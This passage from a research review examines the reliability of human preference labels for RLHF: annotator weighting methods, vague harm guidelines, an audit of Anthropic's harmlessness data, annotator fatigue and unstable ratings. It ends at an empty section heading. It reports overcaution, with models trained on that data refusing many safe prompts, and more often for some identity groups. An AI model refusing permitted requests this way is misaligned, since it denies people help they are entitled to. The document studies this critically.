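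An annotator can also get a low score for having a different standard. Suppose three of five careful annotators prefer short answers, two prefer detailed ones, and the two standards favor the same response on half the pairs. The model treats the majority's standard as the truth, so the three score 100% and the two score 50%, the same as coin tosses, and the minority's votes stop counting. If the standards conflicted on 70% of pairs, the two would score 30%, and Dawid–Skene, GLAD and Crowd-BT would treat their votes for the detailed answer as evidence for the short one, while MACE would only ignore them.

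In this case the reliability score measures conformity. The labels distinguish the two people from bad annotators only in that the two agree with each other more often than they would by chance. This problem is more serious for chatbot answers than for photographs with a known answer, because annotators of preference pairs often disagree for legitimate reasons.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

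In July 2026 Huang and colleagues applied Dawid–Skene to preference training in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They used the helpfulness judgments on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, labeled by 227 annotators, and 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2.

RGPO first reduces every judgment to A, B or tie, then runs EM. It keeps the likeliest label for each pair and drops the pair if that label is a tie. Each annotator's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly, one for each true label. RGPO then computes the reliability-weighted share of votes for each response, leaving out ties, and turns it into a weight:

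$$s = 1 - H(P), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

*H* is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ is a constant, normally 1. The weight multiplies the pair's loss in DPO training. If all annotators are equally reliable, the formula gives a 4–0 vote a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50, so even a tied vote counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

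Reliability on MultiPref averaged 0.646, with most annotators between 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who always recognizes the better response but never calls a tie would score 0.67, and someone guessing at random among the three labels would score 0.33. The average therefore does not mean that annotators picked the worse response 35% of the time.

The share of pairs labeled as ties rose from 12% under equal voting to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, that leaves 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with making training more efficient, but training time and the number of pairs both fell by 19%.

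To measure the effect on behavior, they trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO. They then tested the models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges whether each answer beats one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate that corrects for answer length. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount.

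With DPO and IPO, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 3.0. SimPO gained more. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 69% to 85% with Qwen on MultiPref, and from 12% to 26% with Llama on HelpSteer2, which was still below the untrained Llama model's 32%. After correction for length, the same RGPO model beat the untrained one by 40% to 30%.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the win rates, in percent, for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref:

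| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Equal voting, low-confidence labels removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without weighting | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid–Skene step, and weighting without it has almost no effect. But that step also removes many more pairs as ties, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better labels and how much from removing doubtful pairs. The low-confidence filter is only a partial check, because it removed 4% of the annotations. A better comparison would have used equal voting and dropped the pairs with the closest votes, removing as many as the Dawid–Skene step did.

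Some of the differences may also be noise. The published settings list a single random seed. Across the values of λ tested, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% and the Arena-Hard score from 44.3% to 46.6%, with no steady trend. But all six values beat equal voting on both measures, which suggests a real but small improvement.

Reliability scores are uncertain for annotators with few labels. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator on average, but some annotators have very few, and Huang and colleagues found that these annotators account for most of the scores below 0.4. The method doesn't adjust for this uncertainty. A prior like GLAD's, which pulls uncertain estimates toward a typical value, would help.

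Huang and colleagues also argue that their scores allow for difficulty, so that people who label many ambiguous pairs aren't penalized. That seems too strong. If the model assigns A and B equal probability, either answer earns half credit, so the score of an annotator with many such pairs will drift toward 50% regardless of skill. GLAD adds a difficulty term to deal with this.

HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so RGPO assigns all the labels listed first to one annotator, all those listed second to another, and so on. This treats roughly 1,000 annotators as six. The six scores range from 0.479 to 0.699. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are not real identities but point to consistent differences between positions, such as higher ratings in the first three. But the positions may differ for reasons unrelated to skill. Most samples have only three labels, so the later positions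 cover a smaller set of pairs, which may be harder.

None of the benchmarks tests whether the inferred labels are correct. If the judge shares the majority's preference for polished answers, for example, a method that gives the majority more influence will score well even when the minority was right. Experts could test the labels directly by checking the pairs on which RGPO and equal voting disagree.

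### One label per pair, or no names

Huang and colleagues note that few public preference datasets have several labels per pair. Many also omit annotator identifiers. With only one label per pair, researchers can't compare annotators' answers on the same pair, and someone who is right 90% of the time leaves the same kind of record as someone who is right 60% of the time. Without identifiers, researchers can't group labels by annotator to look for patterns.

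Estimating reliability from single labels therefore requires another source of information. One option is to add gold questions, whose answers are known. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes another, a 2017 approach that trains a classifier on the labels and counts annotators as reliable when they match its predictions. However, the classifier learns from the same annotators, so if most of them share a bias, annotators are again judged against it.

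Cai and Li's own method is for ordinary users, who sometimes see two answers in ChatGPT and choose one. Users know what they wanted, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully, and a company can't easily give them gold questions. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one known to be better. Attentive users should pick the better model more often, while careless ones will pick each about half the time. The probability that user *j* picks the better model's answer is

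$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where μ is how often fully attentive people would prefer the better model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the better model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a careless one in about 25. The method ignores the text of the prompts and answers and uses only these counts. EM estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and from that the likely attentiveness of each one.

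The counts alone can't separate η from μ. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. But with 50 comparisons and a true value of 0.74, the estimate could easily be off by 0.1. An error in μ rescales everyone's score, so it matters less for ranking users than for setting an absolute threshold. In simulations, Cai and Li identified attentive users about equally well whether they knew μ or had only a rough prior for it.

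The experiments had no real users. Most simulated 400 people with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices and picking the careless ones at random. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users for DPO training raised the win rate over the untrained model in all four main experiments, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%.

A larger gap between the two models makes careless users easier to spot, but very weak answers are less useful for training. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering. With μ at 0.74 or 0.98, filtering raised the win rate to 64%, compared with 67% for a filter that knew each user's true attentiveness.

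The simulation assumes that every attentive user has the same taste. Real users may prefer the weaker model's answers because they are shorter or use simpler words. Someone who carefully chooses those answers half the time will look the same as someone who clicks at random, and the filter will remove both. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic, with a separate μ for each group. This would help if tastes vary by subject, but not if they vary among people who ask about the same things.

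## Vague guidelines and what annotators put in their place

Careful annotators often apply different standards because their guidelines don't supply one. Suppose the guidelines say only to pick the less harmful response, and a user asks which painkillers are dangerous to take with alcohol. One response lists them and the other refuses to answer. One annotator picks the refusal because they think a list could help someone hurt themselves. Another picks the list because they think withholding a safety warning is the greater harm. Each can apply their own standard consistently to thousands of pairs, but if the developer wanted users to get the warning, the first annotator's labels on such pairs are all wrong.

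Selecting annotators for consistency can change the standard that the labels reflect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators rated harm from 0 to 100, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who uses this filter to remove noise also makes the dataset stricter about harm, whether or not they want that.

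### What annotators think "unsafe" means

Developers could ask annotators to explain their standards, but explanations take time to write, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the standards from the labels. The researchers used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. A language model identified features of each conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. For each annotator, the researchers then fitted rules that predict an "unsafe" label from combinations of these features, and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

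The task was to judge only the chatbot's response, but some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful. Others marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such responses safe, but the guidelines didn't clearly cover them. A clearer instruction would stop annotators from judging the user's words, but for changes of subject and follow-up questions, someone has to decide what the chatbot should do.

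To test the method, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label text while treating either weapons or drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly left out the exempt topic. Differences between people are subtler, and each person's rules come from only 350 labels, so some of the rules may be coincidences.

### Whose judgment the annotator is giving

Even a precise definition of "offensive" leaves open whose opinion the developer wants. Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur. Response 1 prints the word and Response 2 replaces it with asterisks. An annotator could think the company would probably prefer Response 2 and most listeners would prefer Response 1, and have a separate view about what chatbots ought to do.

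Coyne calls the three possible jobs extension, evidence and authority. Evidence can concern either a fact or a community's standards, and the difference affects who should do the labeling and how to interpret disagreement:

| What the annotator supplies | A question that asks for it | Suitable annotators | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment (extension) | Which response fits company policy better? | People who judge as the designers would | Someone misread the designers |
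| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, which response is more accurate? | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's standards | Which response would most people find more offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
| A decision (authority) | Which response should the system be allowed to give? | A random or representative group | People want different things |

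Most published instructions leave the job unclear. InstructGPT's labelers had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that they could have judged this by company policy, community standards or their own views. If labelers choose different standards, the dataset will combine answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement between annotators, but InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which isn't low for this kind of work. They may have learned the missing standard from OpenAI's researchers, who answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

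Instructions can also combine a general question with specific ones. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that tells a language model to use its overall judgment about whether a response is harmful. The prompt then asks whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. A response that reveals a stranger's medical history may fit none of these descriptions. An annotator who treats the list as complete will call it harmless, while one who relies on overall judgment will probably call it harmful.

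Other parts of a project can undermine clear instructions. If a developer asks about community standards and then dismisses annotators who disagree with the designers, the remaining labels will mostly reflect the designers' opinions. Coyne warns that a company could then publicly attribute its own choices to the crowd. Coyne also criticizes Anthropic for discussing hard cases with its crowd workers on Slack, which would mix the researchers' judgments with the workers'. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems, so this example is weak.

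Some combinations make sense. For example, if designers want the chatbot to follow community standards, an annotator who reports those standards is also doing what the designers want. For other combinations, Coyne recommends asking about each quality separately and deciding whose judgment counts for each one. The crowd workers in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

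### When principles conflict or don't apply

A developer could replace the word "harmful" with a list of principles, but annotators would still have to use their own judgment when two principles conflict or none applies. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom "discretion" and propose a way to measure it. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, from the Collective Constitutional AI project. For each preference pair, GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

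The principles are in consensus if at least one favors a response and none favors the other. They are indifferent if none favors either response, and they conflict if some favor one response while others favor the other. For example, if a user has a headache, "be helpful" may favor suggesting an aspirin while "refer to experts" favors suggesting a doctor. The principles determine the label only when they are in consensus. Buyl and colleagues found conflicts in about 15–20% of pairs in the two datasets they studied, Anthropic's harmlessness data and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF.

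Buyl and colleagues then measured how often an annotator went against a consensus among the principles, which they call arbitrariness. The rate for human annotators was 28.9% on Anthropic's data and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The term is too harsh, because the principles were chosen after the annotators had finished, a single principle can create a consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, and GPT-4o can misjudge a response. The lower rate on PKU-SafeRLHF might reflect its more specific harm categories, but the two datasets also differ in prompts, responses and annotators.

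For conflicts, they gave each principle *c* a weight *w* that describes how strongly an annotator favors it, using the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

In Anthropic's data, human annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they didn't put any one principle first in every conflict. They gave little weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect, since they had to judge only harm.

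Sorting the principles by weight gives each annotator a ranking. Buyl and colleagues compared rankings by counting how many pairs of principles two annotators put in opposite orders, so unrelated rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. The table gives results for Anthropic's data (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU), in percent:

| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking differs from people's, HH | Ranking differs from people's, PKU |
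|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

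The reward models learned priorities fairly close to the annotators'. On Anthropic's data, they also went against the consensus less often than the annotators did, perhaps because training averaged out some of the annotators' mistakes. GPT-4o almost never went against the consensus, but the consensus was itself based on GPT-4o's judgments.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may fail to pass on people's priorities from the reward model to the policy, but their evidence for this is weaker. They asked the policies to judge pairs of responses, although RLHF trains a policy to write them, and the results had barely changed from before training. Llama-3 8B disagreed with the consensus on two-thirds of Anthropic's pairs, which is worse than chance. That may reflect how a small model handles a two-option question more than what it values.

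Language models that label data by written principles have discretion too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares responses using such principles. According to an Anthropic explanation that Buyl and colleagues quote, the model uses one principle at a time, so when principles conflict, the outcome depends on which one it is using.

### A dataset that left harm undefined

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, from 2022, is the best-studied case of data labeled without a defined standard. Bai and colleagues wanted to test training methods, not to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They expected human feedback to be most useful for intuitions that are easy to express but hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that a large, varied set of opinions would be about as useful as a smaller set with more checking.

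For the harmlessness part of the dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. At each turn they picked the *more* harmful of two responses. The dataset records the other one as preferred, though no worker had to judge it to be good. Bai and colleagues chose this design because they wanted workers to explore the chatbot's weaknesses fully, and because asking workers to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response had confused them and caused errors in early versions.

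Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the result in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 400 of the preferred conversations to develop three categories, then classified a random 10% of the 42,000 in the harmlessness part. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, meaning that the chatbot produced nonsense, repeated the question, asked for more information or didn't understand. In the remaining 43.7%, which were harmful, the chatbot answered the harmful request or expressed hateful opinions about minorities.

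In one pair, a user posing as a detective asks about framing a homeless man for murder. The preferred response asks whether the user has any homeless friends to frame instead, and the other suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. A worker can label such a pair correctly, so the 43.7% figure does not measure how often the labels are wrong. The pair can still teach a reward model that one bad answer is worse than another, but not what a good answer looks like.

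The audit's own labels are also uncertain. The researchers did the labeling themselves and classified each conversation once. When they relabeled 400, the total in each category barely changed, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which with these proportions means about 70% agreement. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than any single label. In one case, the researchers disagreed about whether mild criticism of the Black Lives Matter movement was acceptable or harmful. Workers had also steered the conversations toward harm, so some of the harm may be in earlier turns that both options share.

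The lack of a definition probably shows most clearly in the prompts. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while others asked the chatbot whether time flows only forward, or what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't mark how serious each harm is, so all the pairs count equally in training.

### What models learned from it

To test what models learn from the dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues used three older models without extensive safety training (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B). They trained one version of each on the helpfulness part alone, one on the full dataset, and one on the full dataset without prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained each version to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it with DPO.

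The main test, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how to terminate a contract, resemble unsafe requests. The researchers generated 25 responses to each prompt and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused (%) | Unsafe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
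| GPT-2 | Helpfulness only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7 | 61.2 |
| GPT-2 | Without identity terms | 23.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia | Helpfulness only | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0 | 44.2 |
| Pythia | Without identity terms | 17.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT | Helpfulness only | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| OPT | Full | 26.0 | 62.5 |
| OPT | Without identity terms | 21.4 | 59.3 |

Training on the full dataset made every model refuse many more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. But phrase matching can't distinguish caution from confusion. Pythia's response to a question about terminating a contract was an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the question, as in many of the "unhelpful" preferred responses. Some of the apparent safety gain on unsafe prompts may also be confusion.

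In a second test, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The safe prompts came from an XSTest category of nonsensical questions about real groups, to which "I don't understand" can be a reasonable answer. That makes the high rates less alarming, but it doesn't explain why the rates differed between groups, because the questions were otherwise identical.

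Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part of the dataset, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness part. Removing the prompts with identity terms cut the training data by only 4%, yet models trained on the rest refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term. This is the audit's best evidence that a specific feature of the data caused a specific behavior.

### Did the missing definition cause the refusals?

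Chehbouni and colleagues argue that leaving harm undefined caused problems later. Their training runs show that the dataset makes small models refuse more, but no run used a comparison dataset with clear guidelines. The models trained only on helpfulness data can't serve as that comparison because they had no harmlessness labels. Defining harm also might not have changed which groups workers mentioned when they tried to provoke hateful replies.

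A clear definition also can't supply a good response when both options are bad. The audit also covered BeaverTails, a dataset whose annotators checked responses against 14 defined categories of harm. They still considered 45% of the preferred responses harmful, about the same share as in Anthropic's data. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the similarity suggests that many of the harmful responses were preferred because annotators had to choose between two bad answers. Letting annotators reject both, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* did, addresses this problem more directly than a better definition would.

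Bai and colleagues had already noticed overcautious models, including some that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They thought refusing was easier to learn than being helpful. They also blamed their decision to have workers pick the more harmful response, which left the models without examples of a skilled reply to a harmful request. They partly solved the problem without defining harm, by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training. They recommended that future workers choose the best response instead of the more harmful one.

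The audit's training method may have made matters worse. Its first stage taught the models to imitate the preferred responses, including the confused ones. Bai and colleagues had no such stage, so their models learned from preferred responses only through comparisons.

### Experiments that changed the instructions

The clearest evidence that guidelines matter comes from hate speech labeling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that relied on their own views, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech and a question that discouraged personal opinion, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. If the same is true of chatbot responses, adding a one-sentence definition of "harmful" would do very little to improve agreement.

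A pilot study in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) found a smaller difference. Fleiss's kappa was 0.54 when people applied the definition in Malta's criminal code, and 0.69 when they answered a series of narrower questions, such as whether a comment targeted a minority. The questions changed the form of the task as well as the definition.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) studied a setting closer to preference training. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw guidelines and notes on the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer needed. It was 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models. The experiment didn't test guidelines separately from the other notes. The three groups also labeled different sets of pairs. Reward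 models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points in a preliminary check, nearly as much as the 0.7 points the guidelines and notes seemed to add.

None of these studies changed only the guidelines for a set of preference pairs and then compared the resulting models. Coyne calls for research on how instructions affect annotators' judgments. A direct test would randomly give annotators vague or detailed guidelines for the same pairs and train a model on each set of labels. It would also help to know which guideline lay behind each label, which *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out is lost in ordinary labeling. Asking annotators to give a guideline with each label may not be enough, because they can pick the label first and then look for a guideline that justifies it.

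## Fatigue, inattention and answers that change

Clear guidelines only help if annotators read the responses. Comparing two long answers properly means reading both, checking doubtful claims and weighing the differences. Someone on their ninetieth pair of the day may do only part of that. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991, arguing that people satisfice more when a question is hard, when they are less able to answer it, and when they have little motivation. They may take the first acceptable option or give the same answer to a whole series of questions.

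Tiredness makes the task harder and lowers motivation, and a deadline leaves less time to read. A tired or rushed annotator comparing chatbot responses might skim the opening lines, pick the longer or more neatly formatted response, or keep choosing the response on the same side.

### What a shortcut does to the labels

These shortcuts affect a reward model differently. Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time when they read both responses, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. If they skim one pair in five and pick the longer response, their accuracy falls to 78%, and they choose the longer response 60% of the time overall instead of 50%. If they pick the left-hand response on those pairs instead, their accuracy also falls to 78%, but they still choose the longer response half the time, provided the order is random. An accuracy check would not distinguish the two habits,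 but picking the longer response teaches the reward model to favor length, while picking the left-hand one only adds random error.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the general problem by letting each response's score depend on the annotator's state *s*, such as rested or tired. The labels then reflect an average over states:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1 \mid s) - r(x,y_2 \mid s)\big)\big]$$

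Suppose the question about cooked rice has a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Rested annotators rate the short answer 2 points higher, while tired annotators, who prefer longer answers, rate it 1 point lower. Rested annotators will then pick the short answer 88% of the time and tired ones 27%. If tired annotators supply 30% of the labels, the short answer wins 70% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.8 points instead of 2. If they supply more than 62%, the reward model scores the long answer higher. If rested annotators favored the short answer by only half a point, 35% would be enough.

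As with other systematic errors, collecting more labels doesn't help if the share of tired annotators stays the same. Annotators who get tired on the same schedule may also still agree with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis to test and have no measurements of how much annotators' states change their labels.

### Evidence from annotators at work

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed record of annotation over time for a different task, sentiment labeling. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last,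 or from about 94% matching labels to 68%.

Runs of identical labels grew longer over the same period, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the students were labeling without paying attention. But shuffling the dataset's final labels would produce runs averaging about 1.6, because most of the tweets are negative or neutral. The late runs are only slightly longer, and a batch with fewer positive tweets could produce them even if the students were fully attentive.

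Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came early, while agreement was still high. Students also took about as long to label tweets they agreed on as those they didn't.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and applied similar standards. The labeling tool hid their answers from each other, but they could still talk. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, when the students spread their work over more days. The decline in agreement could reflect tiredness, distraction, diverging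 standards or the end of an early habit of working together. With three people and one series of batches, the study can't separate these explanations.

There is little direct evidence from preference labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the available datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload, so researchers can't check whether an annotator's hundredth label is worse than the tenth. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labeling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. Sessions of that length are common. Participants took an average of 70 minutes to complete the study in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and a median of 65 minutes in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). Both times include a questionnaire.

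Paying per task could add time pressure. At 50 cents a pair, an annotator earns $15 an hour by spending two minutes on each pair and $60 an hour by spending 30 seconds. PRISM and PluriHarms paid at rates of £9 and $15 an hour, but neither study compared ways of paying people.

Developers can't simply discard fast answers. *ResponseRank* starts from the finding that people often answer faster when their preference is stronger, so a quick answer may mean that one response was obviously better. Because some people are faster than others, it compares response times only within groups such as one annotator's labels. Its tests of response times used simulated data, while its tests on language models used agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference.

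Simulations of tired annotators have a similar limitation. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) assigned tasks to simulated annotators partly according to their mood and fatigue, which reduced labeling errors. But the simulation assumed fatigue worsened performance by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another, so it can't show how large the real effect is.

### The same annotator, a different score

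Annotators may also change their answers because they had no firm opinion to begin with. In a 1964 study of political surveys, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. He called such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever they notice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*).

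PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. In PluriHarms, 100 people in the United States used their own values to rate how harmful a helpful answer to each of the same 150 prompts would be, from 0 to 100. They saw the prompts in random order.

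Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a typical annotator's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

One PRISM participant saw "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

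### How many of the changes are real

The overall percentages include many score differences that a careful annotator should produce. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical prompts and responses. In most of the others, someone had given different scores to different responses. An appendix to the paper gives a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening message, so a large pool of matching prompts can easily include different responses that people were supposed to tell apart.

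PluriHarms has a similar problem. Li and colleagues created its prompts by asking a language model for versions of the same request at 11 levels of harm, so two similar prompts may differ in harm by design. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in a way that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator's scores differed in the direction the researchers expected.

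A stricter count in the paper gives 78 strongly inconsistent cases, or 11.6% of the total. In 31 of them, someone rated the more harmful prompt as clearly less harmful. In the other 47, someone's scores for two equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. The table shows how the three equivalent pairs compare:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm scores | Annotators with scores over 30 points apart |
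|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app prompts are the best evidence of unstable judgments. Annotators as a group saw no difference between the two, but more than a fifth of them gave very different scores. The reactor prompts are weaker evidence, because the average fell by 15 points from the first to the second. Many people apparently thought that ignoring alarms sounded worse than maximizing power. They may have been wrong about the danger, but the wording did differ. The low rate for the Goldman Sachs prompts may partly reflect that scores had little room to vary, since almost everyone scored them near zero.

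Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at identical repeats in PRISM. In 44 cases, the same person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

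They only examined repeats with different scores, so the 44 cases can't show how often people change their minds about identical responses. To estimate that, they would also need to count the repeats with similar scores.

Some of the 44 may be cases where the same text appeared twice on one screen, rather than at different times. After the opening message, PRISM showed two responses from the same model side by side, and the model could have produced the same text for both. Four of the nine published PRISM examples, including "Hello", have a score of exactly 50, which could mean that someone left a slider in the middle. The same reply can also be better or worse depending on the conversation before it, which matters for exchanges such as "Thank you".

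The classification also doesn't show why a score changed. Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. When an annotator scored a reply that repeated the user's message 47 and then 1, the researchers inferred that the person hadn't read it properly the first time. But they would have classified a careless click on the reply to "Hello" as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

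The researchers consider inattention as an alternative explanation, but argue against it because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the type of content. The first argument rules out people who never pay attention, but not those who pass an early check and skim an hour later. The second is stronger for the app prompts than for the 44 PRISM cases, because the researchers used content to decide on the cause in the PRISM cases.

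### Does consistency make people stricter?

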